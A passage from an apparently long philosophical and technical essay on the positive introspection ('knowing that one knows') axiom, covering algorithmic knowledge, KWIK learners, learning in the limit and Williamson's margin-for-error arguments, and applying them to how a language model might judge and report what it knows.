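| "Will you reply 'I don't know' to this question?" | "No" |
| "Will you reply 'Yes' to this question?" | "Yes" or "No" |
| "Will you reply 'No' to this question?" | None |

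In the last case, "Yes" would be false. "No" would also be false, because the system would be doing what it denies. If it replied "I don't know", it would know that it was not replying "No", so it should have replied "No". The circularity is harmless for most questions, because they are about facts that the reply does not affect.

Designers can sometimes automate part of the search for an implementation. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) describes a cycle in which the designer guesses an ordinary test, software checks whether it matches the knowledge test, and the designer revises the guess until the two match. The software needs a model of every possible run. Nobody has such a model for a system that answers questions about the world in general, so a developer can state the three instructions for a language model but cannot verify that it follows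 them.

### Knowledge that the system computes

Moses points out that a designer has to get the necessary information to the system and make sure the system detects that it has this information. Fagin and colleagues treat the second task with *algorithmic knowledge*. They divide a system's state into data and an algorithm. The algorithm takes a statement and the data and returns "Yes" if it determines that the system knows the statement, "No" if it determines that the system does not, and "?" if it cannot tell. The system algorithmically knows a statement if the algorithm returns "Yes". In the encryption example, the eavesdropper and the intended reader both know the text in the ascribed sense, but only the reader has an algorithm that can recover it.

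Such a verdict is a second-order judgement, and it can be wrong. A second-order judgement is *sound* if it is "known" only when the system knows the answer, and *complete* if it is "known" whenever the system knows the answer. An algorithm that always returns "?" is sound but useless, and one that always returns "Yes" is complete. In Fagin and colleagues' slightly different definitions, soundness also requires every "No" to be correct, and completeness means that the algorithm never returns "?". An algorithm with both of their properties is also sound and complete as defined here.

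For a language model, positive introspection amounts to completeness. The axiom requires the model to judge reliably that it knows an answer whenever it does, but places no requirement on its judgement when it doesn't. A model that claims to know the answer to every question therefore satisfies the axiom, since it never fails to recognize an answer it knows. But its false claims to know lead it to give users wrong answers, so a developer who wants to prevent wrong answers must also require soundness, meaning that the model claims to know an answer only when it does.

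If "known" and "not known" are the only possible verdicts, soundness amounts to axiom 5, which is demanding because the verdict must be "not known" whenever the model does not know. Allowing the verdict "?" weakens this requirement, since the model no longer has to recognise its ignorance as long as it does not claim knowledge. Abstention by default works with the weaker requirement because the system abstains on both "?" and "not known".

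Algorithmic knowledge need not satisfy positive introspection. Halpern and Pucella prove in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that if the algorithm is unrestricted, the laws of propositional logic still hold, but no axioms about knowledge hold in general. For example, a program might look up statements in a table that contains "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing about the program itself. It returns "Yes" for that statement and "?" for the statement that it knows Paris is the capital of France.

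A programmer could repair this by adding one instruction. When asked whether it knows that it knows a statement, the program runs the algorithm on the statement itself and returns "Yes" if the result is "Yes". The program then algorithmically knows that it algorithmically knows every statement it algorithmically knows. This would be true even if the table were full of errors. This kind of introspection is easy to add to any program that can call itself, but it does not make the original verdict more reliable.

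A verdict that is usually right may still be weak grounds for answering. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, study randomized algorithms that sometimes err. They show that a "Yes" from a highly reliable algorithm is evidence for a statement but does not always make it probable, because its probability also depends on how likely it was beforehand. Suppose a model's second-order judgement is correct 99% of the time, both when the model knows the answer and when it does not. In a subject where the model knows only 1% of the answers, half of its "known" verdicts will be false.

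### Awareness and justification

In Fagin and Halpern's awareness logic, an agent *explicitly* knows p if p is true in every accessible world and the agent is aware of p, which roughly means that it can entertain p. Positive introspection can fail because an agent may be aware of p but not of the statement that it knows p, like a small child who has no concept of knowledge. An exercise in *Reasoning About Knowledge* gives a restricted version of the axiom for agents that are aware of the same statements in all the worlds they cannot tell apart. If such an agent explicitly knows p and is aware of the statement that it does, then it also explicitly knows that statement. This resembles the weaker form of the axiom about being in a position to know.

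Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic*, argue that this definition of explicit knowledge is too broad. In their example, a geometry exam asks whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. One student has learned all the necessary facts but cannot complete the proof because a theorem about exterior angles does not come to mind. Under the original definition, she still explicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees, because she is aware of that statement and it follows from facts she has learned.

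Kubono and Tojo add a second kind of indistinguishability, between worlds that differ only in things the student is unaware of. She then cannot tell the actual world from one in which a step of the proof fails, or that world from one in which the angle is not 30 degrees. They count all three worlds as possible for her, so she does not explicitly know the answer. Repairing the three-world example by linking a and c similarly removes knowledge the agent had. A language model that fails a question, then answers it after a hint that contains no new facts, is in a similar position to the student.

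Justification logic treats positive introspection as the result of an operation. The logician Sergei Artemov developed the first such logic, the Logic of Proofs, in the 1990s. Instead of "the agent knows p", it has statements of the form t:p, meaning that t is a justification for p. The counterpart of axiom 4 is

t:p → !t:(t:p).

The exclamation mark stands for an operation that checks t and produces a new justification, !t, for the claim that t justifies p. Artemov proved that every theorem of S4 can be turned into a theorem of this logic by replacing each K with a suitable justification. Removing the checking operation also removes the counterpart of axiom 4.

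A system that satisfies the axiom by construction needs an explicit justification for each answer and a procedure for checking it. Formal proofs meet both conditions, since a simple program can check each line even when the proof was very hard to find. Few other answers come with a justification that a program could check.

### Learners that answer only when every hypothesis agrees

Some learning algorithms also satisfy positive introspection by construction. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes one called *enumeration*. It starts with a finite set of hypotheses, each a rule that labels every input as positive or negative, and assumes that one of them is true. Given a new input, it checks whether all the hypotheses consistent with the labels seen so far agree on the label. If they do, it gives that label. If not, it abstains, receives the correct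 label, and discards the hypotheses that were wrong.

We can treat the remaining hypotheses as accessible worlds, so that the learner knows a label when they all agree on it. Whichever hypothesis is true, the learner would have seen the same labels so far and kept the same hypotheses, so the same worlds are accessible from each one and axioms 4 and 5 both hold. Unlike the lamp switch, the learner also computes its verdict, because checking whether the hypotheses agree is a second-order judgement, and this judgement is sound and complete.

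Soundness depends on the true rule being among the hypotheses. If it is not, the remaining hypotheses may all agree on a wrong label. The learner then gives a false answer that its check still marks as "known", so positive introspection holds even though the answer is not knowledge.

In 2008 Li, Littman and Walsh introduced a general framework for such learners, called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". Inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each input, the learner either predicts a label or abstains, and it sees the correct label only if it abstains. The label may also be a number. A learner succeeds if, for any ε and δ between 0 and 1, it meets two conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

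- every prediction it makes is within ε of the correct value;
- the number of abstentions is at most some polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the complexity of the set of hypotheses.

Enumeration makes no false predictions if the true rule is in its set. Each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses abstains at most N − 1 times.

For some problems, a learner can find out what it knows without listing hypotheses. Suppose a shop charges a fixed price for each kind of fruit, and the learner must predict the total for a basket. If it has seen the totals for two apples and a pear, and for one apple and a pear, it can work out the price of each fruit by subtraction and predict the total for any basket of apples and pears. If a basket contains a plum, the learner abstains. In general, it predicts when the new input is a linear combination of earlier ones,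 which it can check by solving a system of equations. With n kinds of fruit, it abstains at most n times.

Other problems can require many more abstentions. Suppose that inputs are strings of n bits and exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs is positive. There are also 2ⁿ hypotheses, one for each input that could be the positive one. With n = 3, the learner might first receive 000. One hypothesis labels it positive and the other seven label it negative, so the learner abstains. If the correct label is negative, the learner discards only one hypothesis. An adversary can then present the other six negative inputs, so that the learner abstains seven times before only one hypothesis remains. In general, the learner may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is 1,048,575 times when n = 20.

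A learner that guesses "negative" until it is proved wrong makes at most one mistake on this problem, whereas a KWIK learner may have to abstain more than a million times. Any KWIK learner can be turned into a guessing learner by having it guess wherever it would have abstained, and it will then make no more mistakes than the original made abstentions. This example shows that a guessing learner that makes few mistakes cannot always be turned into a KWIK learner that abstains equally rarely.

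Allowing a few mistakes considerably reduces the number of abstentions. Balsubramani describes a version of enumeration that predicts what most of the remaining hypotheses predict, provided few enough disagree. If it may make k mistakes and starts with N hypotheses, it abstains at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) times. For 2²⁰ hypotheses and one permitted mistake, the limit is 2,048. The learner follows the majority if at most 1,024 hypotheses disagree, so each abstention before the first mistake eliminates more than 1,024 hypotheses. If the majority is wrong, at most 1,024 hypotheses remain, and from then on the learner answers only when they all agree.

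The learner always recognises what it knows, but it knows very little because it counts a label as known only when all remaining hypotheses agree on it. This strict standard, rather than introspection, causes the million abstentions. Under the looser working sense of knowledge, a learner that always guesses "negative" would know the label of every input except one before seeing any data. So a developer can get perfect introspection by setting a very high standard for knowledge, but the model will then decline many questions that it would have answered correctly.

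### Settling on the truth without being able to tell

Now suppose that there are infinitely many inputs and at most one is positive. A learner could start with the conjecture that no input is positive and, if it receives a positive one, switch permanently to the conjecture that this is the only one. If every input eventually arrives, the learner changes its conjecture at most once, and its conjecture is eventually correct and stays correct.

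A learner succeeds *in the limit* if, after some finite number of steps, its conjecture is true and never changes again. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently introduced this standard in 1965. In 1967 Gold applied it to language learning, where the learner hears sentences and conjectures a grammar. The philosopher Kevin Kelly later developed a general theory of inquiry in which a question can be decidable in the limit without being decidable with certainty.

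In the example, if there is no positive input, the learner's conjecture is right from the start, but the learner can never tell. After a million negative inputs, the data are still compatible with a world in which the next input is positive. A second-order judgement that came out as "known" at this stage would also come out as "known" in that world, where the conjecture is false, so it would not be sound. A sound judgement would never come out as "known" on negative inputs alone. The learner could claim from the start to have found the truth, and this judgement would be complete, but it would be false in every world where the positive input is still to come.

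Whether this learner violates positive introspection depends on the standard for knowledge:

- **Certainty at both levels:** the learner knows only what holds in every world compatible with its data. The axiom holds, but the learner never knows that there is no positive input.
- **Success in the limit, then certainty:** the learner knows its conjecture once it has settled on the truth for good, but it knows that it knows only if it can rule out being wrong. The axiom fails.
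- **Success in the limit at both levels:** a learner that also conjectures that it has settled on the truth is right about this whenever it has. The axiom holds, but the learner makes the same claim when its conjecture is false.

Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets connected learning in the limit with epistemic logic. Their learner ranks possible worlds by plausibility, discards the worlds that the data rule out, and believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds that remain. They proved that, with a suitable initial ranking, this method can learn in the limit anything that any other method can. Logicians who work with such rankings often define knowledge as belief that no further true information would overturn. Such knowledge satisfies axiom 4 but not axiom 5.

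Under this definition, the example has the same structure as the two-world model of S4, with "there is no positive input" as p. If there is no positive input, the learner is at v, where it knows p and knows that it knows p. If the positive input is still to come, the learner is at w, where it believes p falsely. The learner's data are the same in both cases, so a model built like this could satisfy positive introspection with no internal sign of which case it was in.

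### What a network trained by gradient descent lacks

Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces its error on training examples. The trained network has an internal state, so the knowledge ascribed to it satisfies S5, as the lamp switch's does. But the network lacks most of the features that make introspection work in the other systems.

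Training leaves the network with a single setting of the weights rather than a set of hypotheses. Many other settings would fit the same examples about as well but give different answers on other inputs. The network cannot compare the answers from all these settings to check whether its training data settle a question. Sampling several answers from the network does not provide this comparison, because they all come from the same weights. Developers can train several networks and compare their answers, but those networks would be a tiny sample of the possible settings and could all learn the same error from the same text.

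The network also has no table of facts that a program could check for a missing entry. It can write out its reasoning, but gradient descent does not guarantee that this reasoning produced the answer, and usually no program can check it. A developer can add a proof checker for formal mathematics, and the combined system's judgement about the proofs it accepts is then sound.

KWIK learners receive the correct label every time they abstain, but a model that declines a user's question usually does not. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies this lack of feedback in simpler learners. Learners in the limit need a stream of data that eventually exposes every false conjecture, but developers usually stop updating a model's weights before release, so any errors it has at that point remain. More training of the same kind might not remove them, because training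 a network to predict text does not discourage a popular error that keeps appearing in the text.

Developers can train a network to predict whether its own answers are correct, but it learns this second-order judgement from examples, just as it learns its answers. No theorem guarantees that the judgement is sound or complete, so developers have to test it.

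## The margin-for-error argument against the axiom

A network that learns from examples to judge its own knowledge will probably make some errors. Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that even slight imprecision makes positive introspection fail. He gives two arguments, a general one about conditions such as feeling cold and a narrower one about judging a tree's height by eye. The arguments rely on different assumptions, and critics have disputed nearly all of those assumptions.

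### A morning that slowly warms

A condition is *luminous* if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are in it. The weaker form of positive introspection is therefore the claim that knowing is luminous. Williamson holds that hardly any condition is luminous, and he argues for this using the example of feeling cold, which looks like one of the best candidates for a luminous condition.

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends carefully to whether she feels cold, so whenever she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, divides the morning into milliseconds and sets out four claims:

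- **Luminosity:** if she feels cold at one moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
- **Margin:** if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
- **Start:** she feels cold at dawn.
- **End:** she does not feel cold at noon.

These claims cannot all be true. She feels cold at dawn, so by luminosity she knows it, and by the margin claim she still feels cold a millisecond later. The same two steps apply at each later millisecond, so if dawn is at six, repeating them 21.6 million times implies that she feels cold at noon. But the example stipulates that she feels cold at dawn and does not at noon. We therefore have to give up either luminosity or the margin claim, and Williamson gives up luminosity.

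The argument does not need a vague word, though some critics suspect that it merely exploits one, since it resembles the ancient paradox in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time. Srinivasan suggests supposing that a person feels cold exactly when she has at least 100 units of some sensation. Someone with exactly 100 units is then just barely cold, and the argument still applies to her.

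Smith, in *Is ~K~KP a Luminous Condition?*, gives a more direct version using the last millisecond at which the woman feels cold. If she does not believe at that moment that she feels cold, she does not know it. If she does believe it, she could easily have gone on believing it for one more millisecond, when it would have been false, so her belief is too precarious to be knowledge. Either way, she feels cold without knowing it.

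People also gain and lose knowledge gradually. Someone backing away from a road sign slowly loses the ability to read it. By the same reasoning, at the last moment when she knows what the sign says, she does not know that she knows it.

### Whether knowledge has to be safe

Williamson bases the margin claim on *safety*, the requirement that a person knows p only if they could not easily have believed p falsely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names him, Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard as its foremost defenders. Srinivasan illustrates it with someone who looks out of a window and correctly believes that it is raining, unaware that a prankster has covered the window with a screen that shows a film of rain. She would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped, so she does not know that it is raining.

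Neta and Rohrbaugh (2004), in *Luminosity and the safety of knowledge*, argue that the requirement is ambiguous. On one reading it is obviously true but no use to Williamson, and on the other it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one of their examples, in which a man drinks a glass of pure water next to someone who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, as she very nearly did, she would have put a tasteless, colourless toxin in his glass. He could easily have been wrong to think the water was pure, but Neta and Rohrbaugh say he knows it is.

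In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker also criticises Williamson but finds examples of this kind unconvincing. He thinks either it is unclear that the person knows, or it is unclear that the two cases are similar enough for safety to apply. A lost lottery followed by a poisoning does seem a bigger change than a millisecond of warming, but nobody has an independent measure of similarity. Srinivasan acknowledges that judgements about which cases are similar depend partly on judgements about who knows what, so a determined critic can always deny that two cases are similar enough.

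Developers can settle this by stipulation, because they choose which rewordings of a question count as similar. The working sense of knowledge is stricter than safety. In *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, Égré (2006) distinguishes safety, which means avoiding false beliefs in similar cases, from *robustness*, which means tending to have true beliefs in them. A model that answers correctly under one wording and abstains under another is safe but not robust. Égré finds a similar idea in Plato, where Socrates asks about a pupil who correctly begins "Theaetetus" with "Th" but begins "Theodorus" with "T". Theaetetus agrees that the pupil does not know the first syllable of the names.

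### From safety to a margin

Even if knowledge requires safety, the margin claim does not follow immediately. Berker points out that safety excludes only false *beliefs* in similar cases. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold at the exact moment she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief. We could close this gap by assuming that if she believes at one moment that she feels cold, she still believes it a millisecond later. But applied repeatedly, this assumption implies that she still believes it at noon, so it fails for the same reason as the claim that removing one grain never destroys a heap.

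Srinivasan closes the gap with a weaker assumption, that people who believe something in one situation are disposed to believe it in very similar situations. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks it holds a lot would be disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. So even if the woman's belief ends exactly on time, it lasts a moment too long in a very similar possible case. That error makes her last true belief unsafe, and the margin claim follows.

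This seems right about people, but it is an empirical claim. Srinivasan grants that other possible creatures could be luminous, but argues that the important question is whether we are.

Berker's main objection is that some feelings may be constitutively tied to beliefs about them. Perhaps no one who has considered the matter carefully believes she feels cold unless she does. The belief could then never outlast the feeling, and Srinivasan agrees that her own assumption would fail. Williamson's defence here is to require p to be true in every very similar case in which the person is *almost as confident* of p, even if that confidence falls slightly short of belief.

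Berker thinks Williamson's requirement demands too much. He imagines the woman's feeling of cold, measured in "freezons", falling from 50 at dawn to −50 at noon while her confidence that she feels cold falls in step from 1 to 0. Suppose she believes she feels cold exactly when she does. At the last moment of cold her confidence is just high enough for belief, and a millisecond later it is just too low. The requirement implies that she does not know she feels cold at that last moment, although her beliefs are never wrong. Berker compares her to a warning light that turns red above a certain temperature. No real light changes colour at the exact moment the temperature passes the limit, but people can still rely on such lights.

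Srinivasan replies that confidence that rises and falls with the facts is not especially reliable. Her character Henry watches glasses fill, and his confidence that a glass is at least half full always matches how full it is. He is a poor judge, because he is still 20% confident that a glass is at least half full when it is only a fifth full. She also describes Mirra, who counts as believing something when she is at least 70% confident of it. Mirra is 70% confident that one row of buildings consists of barns, and it does. She is 69% confident that the row behind it also consists of barns, but those are fake. Because 69% is below the threshold for belief, Mirra has no false belief, but it seems odd to say she knows that the front row consists of barns.

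Srinivasan argues in part that someone with Mirra's confidence in the fake barns would sometimes act on it. This applies to people, who are more willing to rely on a claim as they become more confident in it, but it applies less to a program that answers only above a fixed threshold, because a signal just below the threshold never produces an answer.

Even if Berker is right about feelings, his objection is unlikely to save positive introspection. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can believe they know something when they do not, so knowing is not tied to beliefs about it the way feeling cold might be. Brian Weatherson and Earl Conee, who make similar objections about sensations, both grant this.

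### Judging a tree by eye

Williamson's other argument is about the short-sighted Mr Magoo, who looks at a distant tree and tries to judge its height. Suppose that the tree is 66 inches tall. Égré's reconstruction uses these assumptions:

- **Margin:** if Magoo knows that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall either. His eyesight is too poor to rule out a height that is only an inch from the truth.
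- **Known margin:** Magoo has thought about his eyesight and knows that the margin claim is true.
- **Closure:** Magoo knows whatever follows logically from things he knows.
- **Positive introspection:** if Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it.

Magoo can see that the tree is not 0 inches tall. The argument then runs as follows.

1. By positive introspection, he knows that he knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
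2. He also knows that if he knows this, the tree is not 1 inch tall.
3. By closure, he knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall.
4. Repeating steps 1 to 3 for each height, he eventually knows that the tree is not 66 inches tall.

But it is 66 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood. Williamson concludes that positive introspection is the assumption to reject.

Magoo's argument requires him to know something about his own margin for error and to draw conclusions, while the cold-morning argument requires neither of the woman. But Magoo's argument needs a margin only for what he learns by eye, whereas the cold-morning argument has to apply to knowing itself if it is used against the axiom.

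Critics have concentrated on the premise that Magoo knows his margin for error. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) argues that this premise is ambiguous and, when properly stated, no longer supports the argument. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, distinguish perceptual knowledge from other kinds. Magoo learns about the tree by looking and about the limits of his eyesight by reflection. The premise should therefore be that he knows *by reflection* that if he knows *by sight* that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall.

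This change stops the argument after one step. Magoo sees that the tree is not 0 inches tall, and he works out by reflection that it is not 1 inch tall. The next step requires him to know *by sight* that it is not 1 inch tall, which does not follow. Positive introspection and the margin claim can therefore both be true, as long as the margin applies only to what he knows by sight.

Égré considers an objection from Josh Snyder, who says that people can discover the limits of their sight by looking. At the optician's, a patient may see that a letter is either a D or an O and realise she cannot tell which. Égré replies that her judgement about her eyesight is based on what she sees but is not itself something she sees.

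Williamson thinks that every further iteration of knowledge needs its own margin for error. Égré thinks that reflection can be a reliable routine that needs no extra margin, as when someone moves from seeing rain to judging "I see that it is raining." Some defenders of the axiom similarly hold that people learn whether they know p by considering p itself. Égré regards it as partly an empirical question whether knowing that one feels cold tracks feeling cold. He thinks that knowing that one knows is more likely to track knowing, because both involve the same kind of similarity. Since he claims only that this is likely, his reply shows that the Magoo argument is inconclusive but does not establish the axiom.

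Égré also describes Denis Bonnay's suggestion for building this view into the logic. To evaluate KKp, one checks whether Kp holds at the current world instead of at every accessible world. Positive introspection then holds even when accessibility is not transitive. *Inexact Knowledge with Introspection* argues that a semantics of this kind is psychologically more plausible than Williamson's. But the semantics no longer guarantees that what an agent "knows" is true, so Égré regards it mainly as a logic of belief. The rule for evaluating KKp works much like the instruction that made the lookup program introspective, and it does just as little to make the original verdict accurate.

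### What each iteration costs

A numerical model shows what happens if every iteration of knowledge needs the same margin. Let x be a quantity between 0 and 100, and let p be the proposition that x exceeds 50. The agent cannot rule out any value within 5 points of the true one, so it knows p if and only if p is true at all of those values. If x is 57, the agent cannot rule out any value from 52 to 62, but all of these exceed 50, so it knows p.

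To know that it knows p, the agent has to know p at every value it cannot rule out. At 57 it does not know that it knows p, because it cannot rule out 52, where it would not know p. KKp therefore requires x to exceed 60, and each further K raises that threshold by another 5 points.

Now suppose that a system has to decide whether to assert p on many occasions, with x spread evenly from 0 to 100.

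| The system asserts p only if | x must exceed | Share of occasions on which it asserts p | Share of known cases withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 50 | 50% | none |
| Kp | 55 | 45% | none |
| KKp | 60 | 40% | 11% |
| KKKp | 65 | 35% | 22% |
| p with nine Ks | 95 | 5% | 89% |
| p with ten Ks | 100 | 0% | 100% |

Under the second-order rule, the agent abstains at 5 of the 45 points where it knows p. These abstentions prevent no errors, because p is true at all 5 points.

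The loss grows quickly with the margin. For a margin of m points, up to 25, the rule withholds m/(50 − m) of the known cases, which is a quarter for a margin of 10, two thirds for a margin of 20, and all of them for a margin of 25. The loss also depends on how often x is close to the boundary. With a margin of 5, the rule withholds half of the known cases if x is spread evenly from 45 to 65, and none if x always exceeds 60.

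Even at x = 100, the iterations run out after nine. *Iterated Knowledge* argues that this matters because permission to act tends to require knowledge at every level. Suppose people may drive home only if they are sober. Someone who has had two beers and does not know whether they are sober should not drive, even if they are. So it seems that people may drive only if they *know* that they are sober. The same reasoning applies to this new requirement, so they must also know that they know it, and so on without end.

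A developer who adopts the second-order rule because a system should know that it satisfies the first-order rule has the same reason to require KKKp, and then each further level, until the system would never answer. *Iterated Knowledge* explores several ways to avoid this without accepting positive introspection. One is to let the margin vary. If the margin shrank towards zero as x fell towards 60, an agent with x above 60 could know p at every level. But the agent would have to detect ever smaller differences in x as x approached 60.

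### A graded internal signal

The same arithmetic can apply to a language model. Suppose the model computes an internal signal x for each question, and its answer is correct exactly when x exceeds 50. (Real signals separate right from wrong answers less cleanly.) Suppose a small change in wording can move x by up to 5 points in either direction. The answer then stays correct under every such change only if x exceeds 55, so the model knows the answer, in roughly the working sense of "know", only when x exceeds 55.

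Suppose the model also has a second-order judgement that reads the signal perfectly and returns "known" exactly when x exceeds 55. This judgement is sound and complete at each wording. But at x = 57, a small change in wording can lower the signal to 52 and change the verdict to "not known". The "known" verdict holds under every small change only if x exceeds 60. If knowing that one knows requires the verdict to be reliable as well as correct, positive introspection fails between 55 and 60. With x spread evenly, answering only if KKp would again withhold one known answer in nine. This loss comes from requiring reliability twice, not from poor access to the signal.

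A developer can avoid the second margin by testing answers and verdicts on one fixed set of rewordings. The model then knows the answer if it is correct on the whole set, and knows that it knows if it also returns "known" on the whole set. The range of wordings no longer shifts with each step, so a sound and complete judgement satisfies the axiom. But such a judgement is harder to make, because the model sees one wording at a time and has to judge how it would do on the others.

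### Measured error

De Florio and Fano (2020), in *Williamson On the Margins of Knowledge*, argue that both of Williamson's arguments fail in science, where researchers state the error of their measurements. In the cold-morning example, they replace the woman with many people who repeatedly judge whether it is cold, and they classify each moment by the majority verdict. The majority then judges every cold moment to be cold, but only because this method makes the fact depend on the judgements, much as Berker's objection does.

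One reply to Magoo's argument uses the example of an experimenter who measures a stick with a rod accurate to within j units. She can know only that the stick's length does or does not lie in a range, such as n plus or minus j. When the argument is restated with ranges, its first round yields the conclusion that the stick is not exactly j units long. The argument stops there because the next round would have to start from a claim about a range, not an exact length.

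This seems to depend on which claims one chooses. "The stick is longer than n" also describes a range. If the margin claim holds for it, one round of the argument leads to "the stick is longer than n + j", which can start the next round. As before, repeated rounds lead to the conclusion that the experimenter knows the stick is longer than it really is.

A better reason to think measurement helps is that the experimenter has a definite *reading*. Suppose an instrument shows 57, its error never exceeds 5, and she knows both facts. For all she knows, the true value is anywhere from 52 to 62, so she knows that it exceeds 50. The reading is 57 in all of those cases, so in all of them she knows that the value exceeds 50. She therefore knows that she knows it.

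The margin claim fails in this case. If the true value is 52, she knows it is at least 52, with no margin. But her belief is still safe, because 51.9 could not have produced a reading of 57. *Margin for error semantics and signal perception* takes a related approach, eliminating the margin principle by modelling the world and the agent's perception of it separately. Baltag and van Benthem, in *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Imprecise Observation*, also consider the standard principle defective, though they think it contains valuable intuitions about closeness and uncertainty.

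A system that stores its reading could work in the same way. It would answer when the reading exceeded 55 and would never withhold an answer it knew from that reading. This works only if the assumed limit on the error is correct. If readings could be wrong by 8 points, a reading of 56 could come from a true value of 48, and the answer would be wrong. A threshold of 60 would prevent this. An extra margin can therefore be a sensible precaution against underestimating the error, but this is a different reason from wanting the system to know that it knows.

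### Which premises apply to machines

The argument assumes that people cannot tell very similar states of their own apart, and this is the premise that depends most on human limitations. A program can compare two stored numbers exactly. If "feeling cold" meant that a stored number exceeded 50, a program could detect it without error, and the condition would be luminous for that program. Srinivasan grants that someone whose confidence jumped from 0% to 80% exactly when a claim became true could always know it. Berker notes that physical systems rarely jump like this, but software thresholds routinely do. However, a signal that can be read exactly may still be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, and when a language model describes its own knowledge in words, the description may not be based on that signal at all.

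The assumption that similar cases produce similar beliefs only partly holds for machines. A network's confidence usually changes gradually as its internal values change, but in deterministic decoding a tiny change can change the answer if it makes a different token the most probable. Safety applies because developers want it. An answer that would have been false under a trivial rewording is a poor one to rely on, whatever produced it.

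Many questions put to language models are about facts that do not vary between close cases. For example, Canberra is the capital of Australia however a user words the question. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, shows that Williamson's argument for margins fails when the quantity is fixed across close cases. But whether a model *knows* such a fact can change with the wording, so its judgements about what it knows may need a margin even when its judgements about the fact do not.

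Magoo's argument also requires the agent to know its own margin and to draw every relevant conclusion. A developer can measure a model's error rate and put it in the prompt, but the model may not apply it consistently, and language models often fail to draw conclusions from what they know. Such a model would avoid the contradiction only because it reasons badly, which would not help it recognise what it knows.

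## Knowing that one knows by reflecting on the question itself

Williamson's arguments do not depend on any account of how people find out that they know something. Das and Salow think that the method matters. If people discovered what they know by watching their own behaviour or by a kind of inner perception, it would be surprising if they could always find out, since hardly anything else learned in these ways is always discoverable. But if they could infer "I know p" from p itself, positive introspection would resemble an ordinary principle of deduction.

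### Answering a question about oneself by looking at the world

On a *transparency* account of self-knowledge, people find out whether they believe p by considering p, not by inspecting themselves. The idea comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans. In his example, a person asked whether they think there will be a third world war attends to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as they would if asked whether there will be a third world war.

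In *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, by Byrne and Boyle (2011), Alex Byrne treats this as an inference with a single premise: p, therefore I believe that p. Byrne (2012), in *Knowing What I See*, extends the idea to knowledge and writes such inferences as rules. Das and Salow compare four of them:

- **BEL:** if p, believe that you believe p.
- **KNOW:** if p, believe that you know p.
- **OR:** if p, believe that p or q.
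- **DOORBELL:** if the doorbell rings, believe that someone is at the door.

Someone *tries to follow* a rule when they form the belief it prescribes because they believe its condition holds. They *follow* the rule if they also know that the condition holds. They don't need to have the rule in mind, just as speakers follow rules of grammar without thinking about them.

The rules differ in how good the premise has to be for the conclusion to be true.

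| Rule | Conclusion if the premise is known | Conclusion if the premise is true but not known | Conclusion if the premise is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEL | true | true | true |
| OR | true | true | may be false |
| KNOW | true | false | false |
| DOORBELL | may be false | may be false | may be false |

BEL always yields a true conclusion, because nobody can draw a conclusion from a premise without believing the premise. Someone who trusts a fortune-teller's promise that they will meet a beautiful stranger can correctly conclude that they believe it, even if the promise is baseless and false. Byrne calls BEL *strongly self-verifying*. KNOW is only *self-verifying*, meaning that its conclusion is true whenever someone follows the rule but can be false when someone tries to follow it and fails.

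An obvious objection is that p is terrible evidence for either conclusion. Peterson (2018), in a review of Byrne's book *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*, gives the example that the tallest living person is 8 feet 3 inches tall. This fact does not make it even probable that you believe it. Byrne replies that reasoning from poor evidence usually leads to conclusions that are false or true only by accident, whereas beliefs formed by following BEL or KNOW are true, and not by accident. He admits that this does not prove these beliefs are knowledge, but he sees no reason to think they are not. Peterson is unconvinced, and also doubts that people reason this way.

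Das and Salow need to claim only that following KNOW is one way to learn what one knows. They describe someone packing for a holiday who wonders whether to take an address book. To find out whether he knows all his friends' addresses, he thinks about his friends one by one, recalling where each lives. He concludes that he does know them all and can leave the book at home.

### The analogy with deduction and its three exceptions

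Most philosophers accept some form of *closure*, the principle that anyone who knows p is in a position to know its obvious logical consequences. OR is a typical way of using this principle. Since OR and KNOW both lead from known premises only to true conclusions, Das and Salow suggest that if following OR always puts people in a position to know, then following KNOW may do so too. Closure and positive introspection both have exceptions, but Das and Salow argue that the same three apply to each, so they count no more against positive introspection than against closure.

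People who lack the necessary concepts, such as a small child with no concept of knowledge, are one exception. The same exception applies to closure, since someone may know that her father has a sister but lack the concept of an aunt, and so be unable to conclude that she has one. In *Kumārila and knows-knows*, however, Immerman says that the woman in this example *is* in a position to know that she has an aunt, because she needs no further evidence. On his reading of "in a position to know", missing concepts are no exception to either principle.

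Another exception is knowledge that a person cannot use in inference. For example, a man may be able to dial a friend's number but not recall it. Closure implies that he is in a position to know that the number contains two sixes, which seems as wrong as saying that he is in a position to know that he knows the number. Being able to dial it does not give him a premise to reason from. A language model would be similar if it could complete a sentence with the right fact but could not use that fact in any other task.

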